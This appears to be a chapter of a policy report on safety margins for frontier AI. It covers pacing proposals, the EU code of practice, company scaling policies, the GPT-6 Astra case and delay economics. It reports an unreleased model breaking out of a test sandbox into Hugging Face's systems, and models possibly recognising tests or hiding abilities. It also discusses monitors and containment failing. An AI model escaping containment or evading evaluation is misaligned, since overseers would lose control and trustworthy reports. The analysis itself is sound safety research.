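In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They thought AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. The statement did not propose a target level or rate.

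In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted "pacing" as controlling when AI above a stated capability level is developed. This is a timetable like Nardo's, but based on capability instead of compute. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged companies to slow down because AI was advancing faster than the safeguards (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed.

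On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted stronger safeguards first. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by about 20% in six weeks. A single delay of that length gives a company some time but doesn't change the later rate of growth.

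Amodei's proposals for a law go further. The outlet's longer Chinese version, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, describes two ways he thought the law could slow the most powerful models. It could limit the computing power that companies use to improve AI, or forbid them to train and deploy models above certain capability levels without matching safeguards. He preferred capability levels and left a public authority to set the figures. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. This wait is meant to slow the feedback loop that Whitfill and colleagues left out.

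Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. On this view, better safeguards move the point of catastrophe further away. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that good safeguards mostly work for today's systems, and that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. If he is right, a company that raises its limits as its safeguards improve may be relying on safeguards that won't work on the systems it builds next.

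OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed rising limits of this kind on the same day. The proposal would limit how much smarter than people AI may become, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and as people became more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The margin below 2 °C can similarly shrink as scientists become more certain. With AI, the companies whose confidence would raise the limits also gain from raising them, so it matters who judges the evidence.

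OpenAI favours measuring progress by *perplexity*, alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it had to choose among 16 equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. For example, one company may split a text into 100 pieces and another into 200. If their models predict the whole text equally well and the first has a perplexity of 16, the second has a perplexity of 4. A common method could solve this problem, but regulators would still need to know what a model with a given perplexity can do. MIRI had rejected a closely related measure as a guide to danger for that reason.

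Neither Amodei nor OpenAI puts a number on the limits. Both would rather define them by capability than by compute. Capability is more closely tied to the danger, but developers may learn that they have exceeded a capability limit only after it has happened.

A country that slowed down alone might also lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a more optimistic view of a partial slowdown. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not learn from American models. Slower American progress would give them less to copy, so if the United States limited compute, it would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. Withholding finished models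 from the public might even preserve the lead, but it would not slow capability growth inside the companies.

### If there is no line, or it is far away

Some influential people reject the need to slow down. UA.News lists Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, among them and reports that President Trump was sceptical. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to obtain rules that would hold back its competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas the argument over AI is public. Both sides have commercial motives, but those motives are not evidence of where the danger begins.

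A stronger argument against a margin is that AI has no point of catastrophe to stay below. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", which will spread through the economy over decades and leave time to deal with its harms as they appear. If they are right, AI's harms will build up gradually, like those of soot, rather than come suddenly, like a bridge collapse, and there would be no catastrophic level of compute from which to keep a margin.

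With exponential growth, a line that is far away in FLOP can still be close in time. Suppose it lies at 10³⁵ FLOP, 200 million times beyond Grok 4. If training compute grew fivefold a year, developers would reach the line around 2037. If better methods also cut the compute needed to reach it by a factor of three each year, they would cross it around 2032. Money, chips and electricity may well run short before then, and OpenAI itself forecasts slower growth from about 2028. People who accept that a line exists but expect it to stay out of reach for decades are therefore relying mainly on growth slowing without a policy that requires it.

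## How do current AI rules and company policies build in a margin?

Regulators and AI companies have had to write rules without knowing at what point AI becomes dangerous, or whether such a point exists. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin but does not specify its size. Anthropic set a figure in 2023 and dropped it a year later. Google DeepMind uses early-warning scores, and OpenAI applies stricter safeguards once it can no longer rule out a danger. In August 2026, OpenAI had to do this for a model called GPT-6 Astra, at the highest danger level in its policy.

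### A required margin of no stated size

The EU's AI Act obliges companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

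The safety chapter is the work of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. It names four dangers that every signatory has to consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and harmful manipulation. For each one, Measure 4.1 tells the company to define "tiers" of risk, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers have to be measurable, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached. The company then uses the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for three uncertainties:

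- the source of the risk may change, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment may be wrong, for example because the testers didn't bring out everything the model can do;
- the safeguards may fail, because somebody gets round them or switches them off.

The margin has to be "appropriate" for the risk, and the measure doesn't give a number or a method for finding one. Toxicologists have the factor of 100 and a Pacific fishery council has its formula, but an AI company has to devise its own method. Under Measure 4.2, the company may develop, sell or use the model only if the risk is acceptable with the margin included, and it must also act if it can foresee the risk soon becoming unacceptable. Under Measure 7.2, it must report the margin to the EU's AI Office, along with the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

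The company therefore chooses both the limit and the distance to keep from it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that signatories decide how much risk is acceptable, although they have to define the tiers in advance. The code also lets them express risk in words such as "moderate" and "critical". An inspector can't tell whether one step on a scale of words is a wide margin or hardly any.

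The final code places the margin better than an earlier proposal did. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, wrote a sample company policy for the code's third draft that included safety margins among the standards for running evaluations. The final code applies the margin to the decision about whether a risk is acceptable, so the margin has to cover failing safeguards and later improvements in the model as well as bad tests.

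### One model, three deductions

Suppose a company has a model that could help with cyberattacks. It decides that the risk is acceptable if no more than 2% of malicious requests end in a working attack. In its tests the model solves 10% of the attack tasks, and its filters block 90% of malicious requests. If the filters stop easy and hard requests equally often, 1% of requests get through and succeed, which is half the limit. The company now goes through the three uncertainties in turn:

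| Uncertainty | What might happen | Requests that end in a working attack |
|---|---|---|
| None, as tested | | 1.0% |
| Change after assessment | New tools raise the model's success rate from 10% to 14% before the next test | 1.4% |
| Weak assessment | The true success rate is half as high again, at 21% | 2.1% |
| Failing safeguards | A new trick cuts the share of blocked requests from 90% to 80% | 4.2% |

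If all three happen, a model whose measured risk was half the limit has an actual risk of twice the limit. To allow for all three, the company needs a margin of 4.2, so it can go ahead only if the measured risk is at most 0.48%.

Multiplying the factors like this repeats the toxicologists' habit of combining worst cases. If the weak test and the failing filter are independent errors, each of a size exceeded in only one case in twenty, and errors in the safe direction are equally likely, together they require a factor of about 2.2 instead of 3. The company expects the new tools, so their effect doesn't cancel out and their factor of 1.4 counts in full. The margin is then 2.2 × 1.4, or about 3.1. This makes the highest acceptable reading 0.64%, and the model still fails.

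Another company might assume that new tools add only 10%, that its tests are off by a factor of at most 1.2, and that its filters are off by 1.5. The same calculation then gives a margin of 1.7 and a maximum acceptable reading of 1.17%, so the company can release an identical model. Both companies have considered all three uncertainties, and each could call its margin appropriate. Unless the AI Office challenges their assumptions, the requirement allows both margins.

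### When the test understates the danger

Of the three, a weak assessment is the hardest to quantify, because somebody has to estimate what the tests missed, and that depends heavily on how hard the testers try. The code requires them to use the best available methods for getting full performance out of a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), by a group that campaigns on AI risk, compares what eight companies do. One practice it lists is giving a model five attempts at a task and counting the task as solved if any attempt works. A model that succeeds 20% of the time on a single attempt then scores 67%, provided the attempts are independent. An attacker who can try repeatedly has a success rate closer to 67%, so a company that reports 20% has already used up a large margin.

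*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions that an evaluation rests on. Testers assume they have thought of all the important ways a model could do harm, that their test tasks represent the real ones well, and that they have elicited the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at MIRI, think many of these assumptions can't be well justified at present. They want regulators to make companies state and defend them, and to halt development where the defence is inadequate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists similar limitations, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, that abilities may change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than expected.

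*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, gives the most specific advice on margins. It advises companies to set the threshold for intolerable risk at roughly the point where a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk, before the increase becomes "severe". "Substantial" here means more than merely detectable. The paper also suggests that some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because people can so easily bypass them or train them away.

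They are stricter about models that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them after release. Anthropic had defined its red line for weapons of mass destruction by the ability of a human expert. Raman and colleagues recommend staying well below that, for example halfway to expert level.

How much protection "halfway" gives depends on the scale. Suppose a dangerous project has ten steps, and a novice completes each step 20% of the time and an expert 80%. A model at the halfway point raises the novice's rate to 50%. The novice then has about a 0.1% chance of completing all ten steps, compared with about 11% for the expert, so stopping halfway to expert level on the test removes 99% of the danger. If the project had one step, the chance would drop only from 80% to 50%.

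Raman and colleagues' advice on statistics avoids this problem. Suppose a company decides that a model is too dangerous if it raises people's success at some harmful task by 20 percentage points. In a trial, 30% of 50 people succeed without the model and 42% of another 50 succeed with it. The best estimate of the increase is 12 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −7 to 31. Raman and colleagues describe two possible rules: compare the threshold with the average, or with the upper end of the interval. The model passes under the first rule but not the second. They say that when the interval includes the threshold, as it does here, the result should lead to more testing with a larger sample.

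To bring the upper end below 20, the company would need about 273 people in each group, assuming the success rates stayed the same. The second rule therefore rewards a company for running a bigger study, whereas toxicology studies that use few animals tend to produce looser limits. The rule's weakness is that recruiting more than 500 people may take months, and Raman and colleagues don't settle what the company may do with the model in the meantime.

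### From a sixfold buffer to a judgement

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, contained a numerical margin. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic measured progress in *effective compute*, which counts better training methods as extra computing power. It promised to test a model every time its effective compute grew fourfold, and intended the tests to give a warning while the model's effective compute was still a sixth of the dangerous level.

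The buffer had to be larger than the gap between tests. A model that just misses the warning score may have four times the effective compute by the next test, which leaves a factor of 1.5 before it becomes dangerous. At the rates mentioned earlier, fivefold a year for computing power and threefold for methods, growth by that factor takes about eight weeks. The time can be shorter within a single training run. On a fixed set of chips, a 90-day run that ends at the dangerous level reaches the second test on day 60, leaving 30 days.

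In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with an informal forecast of how much better a model might do before the next round of tests. It would run full tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of other improvements. The old buffer was open to criticism because nobody could show how much more dangerous a sixfold rise makes a model. But outsiders could ask whether Anthropic had kept to it, and an informal forecast gives them much less to check.

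The company could still be cautious under the looser rule. In May 2025 it applied its level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it had established whether the model needed them.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, drops the promise to stop training automatically if adequate safeguards aren't ready, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company wouldn't stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better. In place of the promise, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and a regular Risk Report, which it intends to have outside experts review.

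Anthropic has since revised the thresholds again, and its August 2026 Risk Report lists updated ones for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. In November the company activated part of the policy, according to a *Financial Times* story summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

### Early warnings and "cannot rule out"

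Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company sets an alert threshold below each level, meant to show that a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks without reaching the critical level, and the company brought forward its work on safeguards. That is how a buffer should work, but the company hasn't published a general rule for how far below the critical level an alert threshold has to be.

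OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. "High" capabilities could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capabilities could open up new ones. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

In 2025, when its models became good at biology, OpenAI began to apply the safeguards for a capability level once it could no longer rule out that a model had reached it. The margin therefore depends on the quality of the tests. If they are vague, OpenAI has to apply the safeguards earlier, much as a larger *σ* reduces the catch in the Pacific fisheries rule. But while the fisheries council states what chance of overfishing it accepts, OpenAI has not published a figure for how unlikely a level must be before it counts as ruled out.

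| Policy | Where the margin lies | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | At one sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous model | Safeguards for the next level, or a pause until they are ready |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No fixed place | The company argues in a Risk Report that the risk is acceptable |
| Google DeepMind | At an alert threshold below each critical level | The company prepares its response |
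| OpenAI | Wherever the tests can no longer exclude the level | Safeguards for that level |

### Low marks from outside

SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the companies could do much better by adopting practices already in use.

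The most important result for safety margins is that every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it is willing to accept. Many of the policies rely on words like "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. If a company hasn't stated its limit, nobody can tell whether it is keeping a margin below that limit. Stelling and colleagues want each policy to contain pairs of thresholds, so that if a measure of danger reaches one value, a measure of the safeguards must reach another. They would add a safety margin to these thresholds because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly.

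They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, and that several measured their risk against that of their competitors. The Future of Life Institute reached a similar overall verdict in its 2025 safety index, in which no company scored above a C+. One part of the index, the *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), compares the companies' policies with the text of Measure 4.1.

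SaferAI's scores reflect whether a policy contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. A company may do more or less than it promises. The field is also young, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists setting risk criteria and deciding to accept a risk among the stages with unsolved problems. These problems partly excuse a low score on method, but a company can write down how much risk it will accept without new science.

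### Twenty-five days with GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes that level as the ability to find unknown flaws in secure systems, or to plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human help. OpenAI stressed that the finding was preliminary. It confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level on 1 September, 25 days later.

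The company acted on the suspicion by pausing all work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extending its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. It also paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In this respect the "cannot rule out" rule worked as a margin should, because waiting for proof would have delayed these measures by more than three weeks.

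But the safeguards were late. OpenAI's policy requires protection during development for a Critical model, and on 7 August some of the work on Astra didn't meet the new standard. In mid-August a significant number of tasks were still waiting for secure systems. The company had started to tighten security earlier in Astra's development, but it hadn't finished when the model might have needed it. A rule that takes effect only when a model may already have reached a level leaves no time to build safeguards. An alert threshold like Google DeepMind's, set one model earlier, would have given OpenAI time to build them.

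The 25 days measure how long OpenAI took to find out what Astra could do, not how fast Astra improved. A margin has to cover that delay as well as any growth in ability.

The code's third uncertainty, failing safeguards, had already occurred in July, when another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, concludes that sandboxing, or sealing a model off from other systems, isn't enough for highly capable models. OpenAI now combines several layers of protection and trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

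Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If the same trick defeats all of them, they fail together one time in ten. A model that is good at finding security flaws might find such a trick, so a company shouldn't count on the one-in-a-thousand figure. OpenAI tests for this by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

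It has also shortened its reaction time. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

### How wide would the margin have to be?

The time horizon described earlier, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, gives a way to estimate this. Suppose that danger begins at 160 hours, about a month of human work. A company tests its models every three months, needs a month to get the results and needs another month to respond. A model that just misses the trigger in one test can then improve for five months before anybody stops it. Suppose too that the tests may show only half of a model's true time horizon. If the horizon doubles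 every *D* months, the danger line has to be above the trigger by a factor of

*margin* = 2 × 2^(5/*D*)

| Doubling time | Margin | Time horizon at which the company has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 | 49 hours |
| 4 months | 4.8 | 34 hours |
| 2 months | 11.3 | 14 hours |

The seven-month doubling time given earlier is an average. If progress is faster, a company can avoid most of the extra margin by reacting sooner. With a doubling time of two months, cutting the total delay from five months to two weeks reduces the margin from 11.3 to 2.4. Most of the remaining margin covers error in the tests, which faster testing doesn't reduce. Real models also improve in jumps, when a training run ends or someone gives them new tools, so the code calls for lighter tests at chosen points throughout a model's life.

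The larger difficulty is that METR, which developed the time-horizon measure, regards its estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set of tasks. Only the last of the three triggers in the table is below 16 hours. At the two slower rates, the company could in principle wait until 34 or 49 hours, but it couldn't tell from the tests when a model had reached that point. A result of "over 16 hours" could come from a model at 20 hours, which is safe on these assumptions, or from one at 200 hours, which isn't.

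Once a model passes the tests' ceiling, the company cannot calculate how much margin is left. It can assume the model has reached the trigger, which here means acting at 16 hours with a tenfold margin, or it can go ahead without knowing. OpenAI's rule points to the first choice. If the danger line is in fact far away, that choice restricts models more than necessary, and building harder tests would ease the restriction. In the slowest case, tests that worked up to 49 hours would let the company use models three times as capable as a 16-hour limit allows, with the same protection.

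These figures are only an illustration. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and nobody has shown that danger begins at any particular time horizon. A measure of skill at cyberattacks or biology would have its own ceiling and error, so a company would have to repeat the exercise for each.

### Who may move the threshold?

Anthropic defends its flexible policy by pointing to its experience with the strict one. Several times, its models came close to a threshold and tests couldn't show whether they had crossed it. TuttoTech reports that the biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. The company had hoped that clear thresholds would persuade governments and competitors to act together, but the ambiguous results persuaded few people. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, added that if one company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the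 pace, and the world may end up less safe.

Both arguments have some merit. A threshold based on a bad test can stop a harmless model or pass a dangerous one, and a company that learns its test is bad should change the threshold.

Critics answer that a company that can move its own threshold can do so when the threshold becomes inconvenient. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for saying openly that it wouldn't keep its earlier promises. He still thinks it broke them after other people had relied on them, and that this makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. In a second post, he reads the new policy as a plan the company can change at any time, so everything depends on trust. TuttoTech mentions a related fear that, without fixed thresholds, risk could rise gradually without any single step setting off an alarm.

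The exception for competitors makes this creep more likely. Raman and colleagues warn against judging a new model only by how much risk it adds to what is already available. If each release is allowed to add 10% to the existing risk, each one looks minor, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high. This can happen without any company breaking its rule, because the limit depends on what the least careful developer has already released.

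Kaplan's argument also supports less than the policy allows. It is a reason to carry on when stopping would achieve nothing, but it doesn't explain why a company should have no stated limit on the risk it creates itself. Uncertain tests, the other part of the defence, are normally a reason for a wider margin. OpenAI and Anthropic both treated them that way when they applied safeguards before they had proof that the safeguards were needed. Treating the same uncertainty as a reason to drop the promise to stop would be inconsistent.

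OpenAI faces a similar complaint. In August 2026 it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The changes it described were stricter, with more monitoring and earlier safeguards. Even so, a company that revises its limits as it reaches them does so when it has the most to lose from strict limits.

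The law only slightly limits these revisions. Under the EU code, a company that changes its policy has to record how and why. Measure 4.2 has no exception for risks that a competitor has already created, so Anthropic, as a signatory, can't justify a risk in Europe on that ground alone. It can still decide what level of risk is acceptable, as long as it justifies the choice. California's SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million for a large developer that violates its own published policy. The fines give companies some reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less.

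Some of the companies' own practices make changes easier to see. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives goals that the company has completed or altered. One was to build an automated system that finds ways round the company's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outside hackers it pays to do so. Anthropic recorded this goal as complete in October 2026, almost three months early. Anyone can use the archive to compare the old version of a goal with the new one, though it doesn't stop the company from weakening a goal.

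The decision stays mostly inside the companies. At Anthropic, senior executives, the board and a trust set up to protect the company's public mission must approve big advances in capability. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it. A company could instead adopt a rule that lets it tighten a threshold on its own but requires an outside body's consent to loosen one. It could still respond to new evidence, but the people who gain from a looser limit would no longer decide whether to loosen it.

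By the end of November 2026, OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic had delayed its next training run and had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Flexible policies evidently don't prevent caution. But people outside the companies couldn't have predicted these pauses from the published thresholds, and can't tell from them what conditions would end the pauses.

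## Is a wider margin in AI worth the delay it causes?

Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 may make its next model safer, but if advanced AI will one day cure diseases, delays can also mean that more people die before the cures arrive. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. That is about 7 million in six weeks. A margin in AI mostly requires waiting, so its value depends on how much safety each year of waiting adds.

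### The break-even point

A year's delay is worth having if

*fall in catastrophe risk* × *what the catastrophe would destroy* > *benefits postponed* + *harm from new risks*

Suppose first that AI would prevent all deaths as soon as it arrived. About 62 million people, or 0.75% of those now alive, would then die during a year's delay. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the delay has to cut its probability by about 0.75 percentage points to save lives on balance among people now alive. The required cut is a little smaller if AI is very dangerous, because AI prevents deaths only if it doesn't cause the catastrophe. At a 20% risk, the required cut is 0.6 points.

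If the risk is 10%, safety researchers would have to remove about a thirteenth of it in a year. If the risk is 0.5%, a year's delay can't pay on these assumptions, because even removing the whole risk would save too few lives. The result changes a good deal when one assumption changes at a time:

| Change to the assumptions | Fall in risk that a year's delay must bring |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 points |
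| AI prevents only a tenth of deaths | 0.075 points |
| Life-years count instead of lives | 0.28 points |
| Ten future people count for each person now alive | 0.07 points |
| The delay adds a 0.1% chance that something else kills everyone | 0.85 points |

The life-years figure assumes that people who die in a given year would otherwise have lived another 15 years, because most of them are old, while the average person has 40 years left. If AI also stopped ageing, an 80-year-old could expect to live as many more years as a child, and the requirement would go back to 0.75 points. Counting future people lowers the requirement because they would lose almost nothing from a year's delay compared with losing everything in a catastrophe.

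The last row is based on an argument in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) that a superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so waiting for it leaves them exposed for longer. Whether delay lowers the total risk depends on how large the danger from AI is compared with the others.

The break-even point also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, and so gains from a one-year delay if it cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.07 percentage points. For an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying, the delay would have to cut that risk by more than 5 points.

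### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

AI could also make people much richer, and a delay postpones that. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much danger such growth would justify. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year of use but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can use the AI for as long as it likes and then stop. He made up the 1% for illustration.

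The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones writes a person's well-being in a year as

*u* = *ū* + *c*^(1 − *γ*) / (1 − *γ*)

where *c* is consumption relative to today's and *γ* is the quantity called *η* in the discounting formula for climate policy. Death counts as zero. The constant *ū* makes a year of life worth six years' consumption today, in line with American estimates of about $250,000 and $40,000.

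With *γ* = 2, well-being is 6 today and 6.5 if consumption doubles, but it can never exceed 7, however rich people become. With *γ* = 1, a logarithm replaces the last term and well-being has no ceiling. It reaches 6.7 after consumption doubles and 10 after a 55-fold increase.

Richer people have more to lose by dying, so the value of a year of life rises with consumption. Society should stop using the AI when that value, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. That ratio is 10 here. With *γ* = 1, reaching it takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and there is a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. With *γ* = 2, it takes 4.5 years, during which consumption rises by 57% and there is a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start, whichever value of *γ* it uses, because a year of life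 is already worth 6 years of consumption and the ratio is only 5.

In a second model, the danger comes all at once when society adopts the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking, compared with never adopting it and growing at 2% a year:

| *γ* | Growth of 10% a year | The same growth, and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption, and half the death rate |
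|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With *γ* at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because the gain and the possible loss are both measured in years of life. The value of *γ* is far from settled. For fast growth, Jones's formula gives a limit on acceptable risk of about 11% if *γ* is 1.45, the value Nordhaus used for climate policy, and about 35% if *γ* is 1, the median answer in the survey of experts.

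These limits apply to a choice between AI now and no AI ever. Jones mentions that it may be better to wait while the risk falls, and his own figures imply that a small reduction in risk is often enough to justify waiting. With *γ* = 2 and fast growth, a 4% risk is low enough to accept if the only alternative is no AI, but a year's delay is still worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.12 percentage points. If AI would also halve the death rate, the delay has to cut the risk by about 0.6 points. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* to allow for progress on safety during a pause and, after correcting an error in the code, found that pausing was best under some settings.

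### Bostrom's case for speed

A 2026 paper by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI, studies when to build superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The paper counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to 1,400 years.

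Suppose the choice is to launch AI now or never, and people would live another 40 years on average without it, or 1,400 if they survive the launch. Launching then raises life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 97%. If AI would add only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk drops to 33%.

People can also launch later, when the technology is safer. Let *p* be the risk today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m* the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after it. Bostrom finds that

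*best delay* = (1/*r*) × ln(*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *m*₁))

and that people should launch at once if the formula gives a negative number. He sets *m* at 2.5%, because a constant death rate of one in 40 gives people 40 more years on average. But in reality most of these deaths come late. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies a current rate of about 0.75%, less than a third of what the model assumes. The rate will rise as the people now alive grow older, so 1% is a more realistic figure for a delay of several years. It makes a large difference in some cases:

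| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay at Bostrom's 2.5% death rate | Best delay at a 1% death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | a tenth | none | none |
| 5% | a half | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| 20% | a tenth | 8 months | 8.6 years |
| 20% | a half | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 50% | a hundredth | none | 7.6 years |
| 50% | a tenth | 9.4 years | 17 years |

When the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by 2 percentage points. At a death rate of 2.5%, that year must lower the risk by about 1.9 points to be worthwhile, so further waiting soon stops being worthwhile. At a death rate of 1%, the required reduction is only about 0.7 points. Bostrom's preference for short delays therefore depends partly on a death rate that is too high for the next decade or two. His broader finding still holds, since the best delay remains short when the risk is low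 or when safety work reduces it quickly.

The best delay also depends on other assumptions, and the forum version of Bostrom's paper gives results for several. For the case with a 20% risk, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the best delay from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. If people also value each extra year less the longer they live, the best delay is 1.1 years.

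### When to pause

Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Researchers can only study weaker systems until superintelligence exists, but once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety work. He expects this work to progress very fast for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, and more slowly after that. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely.

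This plan depends on developers being able to keep a finished system contained while they study it. MIRI wants limits on training because it doubts they can. Containment can already fail, as it did when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test. If the most dangerous moment comes during training or testing, a pause before release is too late, and the margin has to come earlier even though researchers learn less from each month of it.

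The length of the pause also has to depend on test results. In another of Bostrom's models, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20% risk then passes three tests in a row about half the time, if nobody makes it safer between tests. Such tests catch the most dangerous systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still help, because developers can launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones.

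### Objections to the calculation

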